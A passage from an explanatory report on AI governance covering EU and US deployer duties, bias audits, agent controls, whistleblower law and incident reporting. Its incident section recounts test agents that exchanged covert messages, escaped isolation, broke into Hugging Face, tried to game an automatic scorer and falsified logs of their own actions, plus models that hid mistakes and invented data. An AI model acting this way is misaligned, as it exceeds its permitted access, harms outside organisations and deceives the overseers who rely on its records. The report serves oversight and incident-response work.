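- monitor the system, and if normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
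- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them.

Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Public authorities must also check that the system is in the EU database, and may not use it if it isn't.

Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank that scores borrowers and a public hospital that uses AI to rank emergency patients both need one, but a private employer that screens applicants usually doesn't. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, who could be affected, the specific risks, human oversight, and what the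 deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the authority, and it can reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment.

Under the Act's grace period, high-risk systems already in service when the rules start to apply come under Articles 26 and 27 only if their design later changes significantly (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank might therefore have no Article 26 duties for a tool it bought in 2026 until the vendor significantly redesigns it, and the bank will know about the redesign only if the vendor has to tell it.

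### US state duties for hiring and other important decisions

Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare. Companies must notify people before such a decision and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, or face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). The law also deals with record-keeping and human review. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) advises companies to watch for the attorney general's rules, which are due before the law takes effect.

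Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take active steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops this duty. Employers should still keep testing for discrimination, because ordinary employment law prohibits discrimination whether or not they use AI.

New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. Illinois requires employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions, and California's employment rules cover discrimination by automated systems. California also has a deadline of 31 December 2027 for risk assessments that include AI, according to Mushahwar. Texas requires healthcare providers to disclose their use of AI, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*. A company that hires in several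 states could adopt the strictest notice requirement as its standard and keep a register of how the states' rules differ.

### A screening tool that favours one group

Suppose an employer uses a vendor's tool to screen applicants for warehouse and office jobs. In one month, the tool advances 400 of 1,000 applicants from Group A (40%) and 270 of 900 from Group B (30%), a ratio of 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Before it started using the tool, the employer had decided to investigate any ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978.

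The analyst who runs the monthly check informs the head of recruitment the same day. The head of recruitment stops the tool from rejecting anyone, hands screening to recruiters, and asks the vendor to preserve the logs and the model version. The risk function leads the investigation, because the recruitment team chose the tool and has vacancies to fill.

The investigators first check whether chance could explain the gap. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap this large would appear less than once in 100,000 such months. With only 20 applicants in each group, 8 successes in one and 6 in the other would give the same ratio but be very weak evidence. Even with 1,900 applicants, the underlying ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.85. The trigger therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove discrimination.

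The investigators also find a similar gap within each job, so the mix of jobs does not explain the overall gap. A different mix could have produced the same totals without any gap within a job. For example, the tool might advance 45% of warehouse applicants and 20% of office applicants, whatever their group. If 800 people from Group A and 360 from Group B applied to the warehouse, and the rest applied to the office, 400 people from Group A and 270 from Group B would advance.

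The vendor then discloses that the tool deducts points for gaps in employment. The employer reruns the 1,900 applications without this factor, and the tool advances 390 people from Group A and 333 from Group B. The rates are now 39% and 37%, and the ratio is 0.95. Hiring managers have no evidence that employment gaps predict performance in these jobs, so the employer has the vendor remove the factor. Recruiters also reread all 1,230 rejected applications, which takes 82 hours at four minutes each.

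The chief risk officer approves the restart. The file contains the original counts, the trigger, the tool's version, the time it stopped, the explanations investigators ruled out, the vendor's answers, the rerun, what happened to the rejected applicants and the date of the next check. An employer could have avoided this work by advancing 18 more people from Group B, which would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8. The fault would have remained, so investigators should look for a cause even when the ratio is easy to fix.

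In Europe the employer might need data on ethnicity or another sensitive characteristic to run this check. Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows a deployer to use such data to find and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data would not work. The employer may not pass the data to other parties, so it would have to compare the groups itself instead of sending the data to the vendor. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

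### Controlling AI agents

An AI agent may act before anyone sees a mistake, whereas a screening tool makes a recommendation that someone can check first. A&O Shearman warns that agents can break rules and cause data loss or system failure even when no one attacks them, and that one error can lead to others. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it has about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in a 20-step task.

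Companies should use technical controls, not only instructions, to limit what an agent can do. For example, if a hospital uses an agent to buy supplies, the agent should have its own account rather than an employee's login. The account could let it read stock levels and place orders of up to €500 with approved suppliers, but give it no access to patient records or suppliers' bank details. The payment system should enforce the €500 limit, because an agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

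A person should approve actions that the hospital can't undo, such as making large payments, deleting records or sending out confidential data. The approver needs to see the action itself, because the agent's summary may be wrong, as GPT-6.1 Astra's sometimes was. Too many requests make approval meaningless. Someone who receives 400 in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so the hospital should let the agent take small, reversible actions without approval.

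Tam also advises companies to set up ways to suspend or disable an AI system's autonomous functions. The company should test these controls on the live system when usage is low. If an agent issues ten refunds a minute and staff take 20 minutes to revoke its access, it will issue 200 more refunds after they notice the problem. The test should cover tasks already in the queue and any other agents the system has started. The company should record how long the shutdown took and what kept running.

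### How many companies do this

In a KPMG survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries, only 11% of organisations reported turning AI into measurable results at scale. Of those, over 80% said they had the overall governance to manage AI risk at scale. A&O Shearman, which reported these figures in November 2026, takes them as a sign that good governance helps companies benefit from AI. Another possible explanation is that successful companies have more money to spend on governance.

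The organisations that reported both results and governance make up only about 9% of the sample, and the figures don't include a governance rate for the other 89%. The answers are also self-reported, and a leader can honestly report that governance is in place without knowing whether the inventory is complete or whether anyone has tested the off switch.

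## Protecting staff who raise concerns

Senior leaders can believe that a safeguard works when the people who use it every day know it doesn't. Staff should usually be able to tell their manager about a problem in ordinary conversation. But a company also needs a reporting channel for cases where the manager is part of the problem or has dismissed it.

### What a working channel needs

A report can get lost or cause trouble for the person who made it at several points, so the channel needs rules for each of them:

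- Staff can report anonymously, and investigators can send them questions without learning who they are.
- The person who receives reports does not answer to anyone whose work the reports might concern.
- The company acknowledges each report within a week and explains what it did about it by a fixed deadline, such as three months.
- Serious reports reach the board in full and bypass any executive they accuse.
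- The company bans retaliation, and someone outside the team checks the reporter's pay and performance reviews for at least a year. If the report was anonymous, this check can start only if the reporter comes forward.
- A written rule states which objections stop work.

Anonymity is hard to protect in small teams. If only six people saw a test result, a report that mentions it must have come from one of them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's frontier AI law, warns that companies will probably be able to identify many anonymous reporters, especially if few people are allowed to use the reporting channel. The law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them. A company can reduce the risk by opening the channel to everyone, removing identifying details before passing a report on, and disciplining anyone who tries to find out who sent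 it.

A head of safety may have the power to pause a launch, but a junior analyst usually doesn't. One workable rule is to pause a launch whenever an employee makes a serious claim that someone can check quickly. For example, an analyst might report that a team ran only 50 of the 300 attacks it recorded running. An independent engineer can compare the record with the logs in a day, and the company would hold the launch until she finishes. A disagreement about whether a correctly measured failure rate is acceptable would go to the chief risk officer instead. Under this rule, a mistaken or malicious report would delay the launch by about a day.

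### Psychological safety and genuine dissent

Amy Edmondson uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can admit a mistake, ask a question or disagree without being humiliated or punished. In the 1990s she studied medication errors in hospital units and found that the better-run units had more errors on record, the opposite of what she expected. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report errors. The study covered only a handful of units, but it shows why a manager should not treat a low number of reports as proof of safety.

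Some companies appoint a devil's advocate to compensate for people's reluctance to speak up. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this practice in laboratory experiments. They compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with the majority to groups in which everyone knew the dissenter had been assigned the role. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions, even when the appointed advocate in the other groups was known to hold the view she argued. In related work, the appointed advocate led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

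The likely reason is that people treat assigned dissent as a formality. These were short discussions among people whose careers were not at stake, so the size of the effect in a company is uncertain. An appointed critic may still help find technical faults, which are real no matter who points them out.

The experiments suggest that companies should protect the people who already disagree. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", their word for habitually critical thinkers. They also list a culture of "no bad news" among the common preconditions of disasters. A manager can start by asking the person with doubts to present them before the group settles on an answer, and by crediting that person in the next promotion round even if the doubts prove wrong.

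### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped after making the same mistake. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports in 1976. Reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System are confidential but not anonymous, so analysts can contact the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and remove identifying details from the report.

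Pilots also have a reason to report, because the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they file a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. NASA sends out alerts about urgent hazards and publishes reports without names, so pilots can see that someone reads their reports.

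Reporting to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary, so the number of reports does not measure how common a hazard is, and nobody can say exactly how many accidents the system has prevented. An AI version would also need stronger employment protection, because pilots who report to NASA mainly fear the regulator, while AI researchers are more likely to fear losing their jobs and shares. NASA receives the reports but does not regulate pilots, and an AI company could copy this separation by sending reports to an outside body with no say in anyone's pay or discipline.

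### What California's law protects

SB 53 gives its widest protection to "covered employees". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes control.

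Nobody yet knows how many people this definition covers. LawAI points out that critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights that leads to loss of property, so everyone who works on information security might count. But a court could limit the term to the team that handles catastrophic risks. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53, such as a false public statement about the company's safety framework.

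Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice and sending an equivalent to new and remote staff, or by sending a written notice each year and having employees acknowledge it. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with recognising that employees need such reminders. To send the notices, a company has to decide who is covered. A guide for company lawyers on the legal site Mondaq recommends identifying these employees and checking that confidentiality agreements leave them free to report. A broad list is safer, because an employee left off it may wrongly conclude that she has no protection.

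Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order temporary protection while the case continues and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other staff from raising concerns. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

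According to LawAI, the fine for retaliation under SB 53 is at most $10,000 per violation, one hundredth of the maximum for failing to publish a required document. An employee may use the reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she can sue for retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if her manager finds out and punishes her. A company can close this gap by promising to protect everyone who reports in good faith.

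### Europe, Connecticut and the federal bill

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants, former workers, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

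A worker in Europe can also go straight to the authorities. The directive protects someone who goes public if earlier reports led to no appropriate action, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The report must concern a breach, which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, so the directive may not cover a danger that no rule addresses. Member states wrote the directive into their own laws and decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, so a company with staff in several countries has to check each country's law.

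Connecticut's governor signed an AI law with whistleblower provisions on 27 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) put these provisions into effect on 1 October 2026 and requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous reporting channel by 1 January 2027. The law copies much of SB 53 but requires only "reasonable" updates, not monthly ones. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes a model that escapes control, unless the model also helps create a weapon or commits one of the listed crimes.

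Connecticut's attorney general enforces its law, with a maximum penalty of $1,000 per violation. The law forbids rules, policies and contracts that allow retaliation. A manager who retaliates without such a rule may not clearly breach this section, so an employee might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

A federal law could remove some of these differences. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Like the other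 federal bills, it will lapse in early January if Congress does not pass it first.

### A researcher and a contractor

Suppose a safety researcher employed by a large developer in California finds that a model can attack a power grid without human help and could cause billions of dollars in damage. Her manager leaves the result out of the company's published risk summary. She is almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53. She can report both the danger and the misleading summary through the anonymous channel, to the state's Attorney General, or to both. If the company demotes her for reporting, she can sue. But if she gives the results to a newspaper, SB 53 does not explicitly protect her, even if an attack is imminent.

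Suppose a contractor from a testing firm ran the same test and reported the same result. SB 53 protects only employees, so the developer could end his contract for reporting it without breaching the law's whistleblower provisions. LawAI thinks a contractor who has worked full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court to treat him as an employee, but he would find out only after losing the work. In the EU, he would be protected if he had reasonable grounds to believe he was reporting a breach of the AI Act. The federal bill would also cover him.

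A company can protect contractors without waiting for the law to change. It can give them access to its channel for raising concerns and write a ban on retaliation into its agreement with the testing firm. This matters because developers often use contractors for the tests most likely to reveal a danger.

### The record at AI companies

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after media coverage and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released former staff from the promise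 unless it bound both sides.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 later addressed part of the second complaint.

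Several leading developers now have detailed whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies on 29 features of a good whistleblowing system, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table shows the four highest-scoring companies' overall scores out of ten, followed by their scores for six features.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
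| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Anonymous reporting with secure replies | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate route for reports about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidentiality agreements exempt safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation for a year afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

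The other five companies scored 1.0 or less. The institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so some scores may understate what companies do. But staff can't rely on a protection they don't know about. Google scored only 2 for making its policy easy to find, although the EU code of practice suggests publishing such policies and reminding staff of them every year.

Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks. Every report would go to its governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Experts would therefore see each report, but so would the executive whose programme it might criticise. Meta has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Current staff can see what happened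 to her, although her case is not about AI safety.

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her opposing a planned erotica feature and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the allegation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages others from speaking up. SB 53's special protection would probably not have helped her, because neither concern fits the law's definition of catastrophic risk. California also alleges that OpenAI discouraged staff from raising concerns.

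The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation case at Anthropic since mid-2025. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. This is a better record than OpenAI's or Meta's, but a lack of reported cases could also mean that staff are too frightened to complain. The institute suggests a more direct test, which is whether at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its notes on the nine companies cite no such survey.

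### Secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to restrict what staff disclose. A test report may describe how to get around a model's safeguards, and publishing it could cause the harm that the employee wants to prevent. Rivals and foreign governments would also want such documents. If every employee could decide alone which secrets to publish, a developer would probably let fewer people see its test results, so fewer people could notice a problem.

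The law can address much of this concern by protecting reports made to a small number of recipients who keep them confidential. California exempts whistleblower reports under SB 53 from public records requests, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. Federal trade secret law also gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected legal violation. Staff can reduce the risk further by naming a test and its date, so that investigators can request the file themselves.

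Restricting who can receive reports works only if those recipients can act on them. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and needs specialist expertise to judge it. The state's official channels are also not explicitly required to keep the reporter's identity confidential. If a report goes to an office that cannot act on it, the employee may feel that the press is the only option. Companies that want to avoid leaks therefore have an interest in regulators with enough staff and authority to respond.

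### Signs that a channel is failing

Late replies are the easiest sign to spot that an internal reporting channel is failing. Other warning signs are that staff take problems to journalists or regulators without trying the channel first, or that people who used it tend to leave within a year. Managers should also look at what the reports are about. If a channel receives 50 complaints about expenses and none about testing, staff may see it as a service for personnel matters.

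An absence of reports is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer with 600 technical staff receives none through its reporting channel in a year. If an anonymous survey finds that nobody saw a problem that managers were ignoring, the lack of reports is somewhat reassuring. But if 40 people say they did see one, none of them reported it through the channel. They may have told a colleague instead or not trusted the channel. The company can ask them why in the same survey. It can also submit a test report, without warning the people who run the channel, and measure how long a reply takes.

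## Handling and reporting incidents and near misses

An employee's report or an automatic alert helps only if the people who receive it know what to do next. An incident procedure sets out these steps in advance, because they usually have to make the first decisions before anyone knows the event's cause or severity.

### From the first alert to a tested fix

1. Detect the event. A monitoring tool, an employee or an outsider notices something unexpected, and one named person takes charge.
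2. Contain it. That person stops the test, cuts off the system's access or withdraws the product, without waiting to learn the cause.
3. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy logs, messages and model versions to storage that the AI system cannot reach.
4. Classify the event by what happened and by what could have happened.
5. Notify the people affected, and the regulators within their deadlines.
6. Investigate the causes, including why nobody stopped the event earlier.
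7. Change the system or the working rules, with a named owner and a date for each change.
8. Check the change by trying to make the same thing happen again.

Recovery and investigation can conflict, because rebuilding a damaged system may destroy evidence of what happened. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers incidents involving high-risk systems, requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If people are in danger, containing the incident takes priority over preserving evidence.

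Classification decides who hears about the event. A developer that tests AI agents could use a scale like this one:

| Level | What the agent did | Who must know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tried to leave its permitted environment and failed | The safety team, within a week |
| 2 | Left the environment without affecting an outsider | The chief risk officer, the same day; the test stays stopped until the officer allows it |
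| 3 | Reached, or may have reached, someone else's system | The chief executive and the board committee, within hours |

If staff can't tell which of two levels applies, they should use the higher one and correct it later.

Deployers need to take the same steps. If a hospital's AI system ranks a patient too low and a nurse catches the error, the hospital should record the near miss and tell the vendor, whose other customers may have the same problem. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

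### Near misses and blame

A near miss is easier to study than an accident because nobody has been hurt and the evidence is usually intact. Near misses are also more common. Suppose a company's AI agents escape their test environment 50 times a year and one escape harms an outsider. If the company investigates only the harmful escape, it has one case to learn from, and lawyers will probably be involved. If it investigates every escape, it has 50 cases and may find the weakness before anyone is harmed.

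When a company blames employees for incidents and near misses, its managers hear about fewer of them. For example, an on-call engineer might let a test of an AI agent continue, and the agent might later do damage. If the company fires her, the next engineer may stop tests sooner, but he will also be careful about what he writes in the log, which investigators need. Investigators would learn more by asking what she could see on her screen, what the rules required, and whether she thought she was allowed to stop an expensive test.

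A blameless review should not protect someone who deletes a log or hides a result. The company should explain this limit in advance, because staff who cannot predict what they will be punished for tend to report nothing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

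METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The table follows the dates in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

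| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of this and of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced this to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service | OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and fixed the weaknesses it had found |
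| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to the hacking test | OpenAI stopped the test, found the link and told Hugging Face |
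| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

#### What staff had noticed

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem 46 days before the attack began. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board. But OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

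The company therefore had much of the information it needed, but that information had not reached the people who could have acted on it. On the scale above, the internet access in May would have been at least level 2, and the chief risk officer would have heard about it the same day.

OpenAI twice let the tests continue after a warning, which resembles the normalisation of deviance. But OpenAI's account is equally consistent with poor communication, since the people who made the later decision may not have known about the earlier warnings.

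The repair on 6 July shows why the last step of the procedure needs time. That afternoon, agents tried to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service and failed, so a quick check would have suggested that the fix had worked. About 47 hours after the service came back, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. Before resuming testing, OpenAI could have had its security staff or its own models attack the rebuilt service for several days. It now plans to run such automated attacks regularly.

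#### What OpenAI was not monitoring

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but mostly when staff used the models for coding. It had given less attention to research work such as training and testing, where it also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Knowing now what to look for, OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

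The company also overlooked a fault in the test itself. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In training, some agents had earned rewards for getting around a broken or impossible task by unauthorised means, which taught them to do it again. Checking whether the tasks could be solved, which may seem like routine quality control, could have removed a main reason for the agents to break out.

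#### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI discovered its role because agents later attacked the company's own systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

If OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for checking severe alerts had applied to this alert, staff would have paused the test at about 12:35, roughly two hours before the agents read the secrets.

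Preserved evidence then helped connect the two investigations. Responders had saved files from an outside account that the agents had used, and they found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

#### What OpenAI paused and changed

By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models that drove the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. Four days later it found another copy from the same family still running. To shut a model down, a company therefore needs a complete list of its copies, including little-used experimental versions.

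OpenAI has since narrowed network access, required stronger isolation for risky tests and extended its monitoring. It is also building tools that can stop all tests of a given kind at once. Its new response plan will define which behaviour staff must escalate, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. These last changes address the failure in June most directly, but OpenAI was still developing some of them when it published the report.

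In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI reacted more strongly to a later escape. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition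 leaves the decision to OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check whether it has been met without knowing which safeguards the company means.

#### How much outsiders could check

The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. They read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside their scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

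METR can therefore support OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not its account of what staff knew or why they let the tests continue. The public has only OpenAI's account of the organisational failure, although much of what the company published is unflattering to it.

The two reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for the answers online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

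The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Either way, investigators should rely on logs that the AI system can't write to.

### Other late disclosures

In the weeks after OpenAI's models broke into real systems during testing, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds the Chinese developer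 Moonshot AI to the companies that reported incidents months after they happened.

These companies differ in their safety frameworks and legal obligations, so OpenAI's particular mistakes cannot explain all the delays. One likely cause is that AI developers were used to treating odd behaviour in a test as a research finding that they could publish when convenient.

OpenAI's handling of another case fits this explanation. Its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki, and the company did not disclose this. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described publicly. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour,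 warns safety challenges remain*, the company has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

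Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, which the safety and alignment teams then put on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The company may publish an early notice while an investigation continues. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

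OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. In another, a model searched public code for exposed access keys, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. The oldest case was from October 2025, about 11 months before the public learned of it.

The framework makes small cases easier to disclose because staff no longer have to explain or fix the behaviour first. But the deadlines are weakest for serious events. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slowest track. The option to appeal to senior leadership would also have done little in the wiki case if leaders already knew, as Reuters reported. Setting a deadline for a short first notice in every case, and allowing appeals to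 the board's safety committee, would fix both problems.

### Legal definitions and deadlines

The legal duties to report are narrower than OpenAI's voluntary framework, because most of them depend on serious harm. California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
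- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

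| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | When the developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, law enforcement or another suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Disputed (see below) | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
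| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, high-risk systems | When the provider becomes aware of the serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other cases | National market surveillance authorities |

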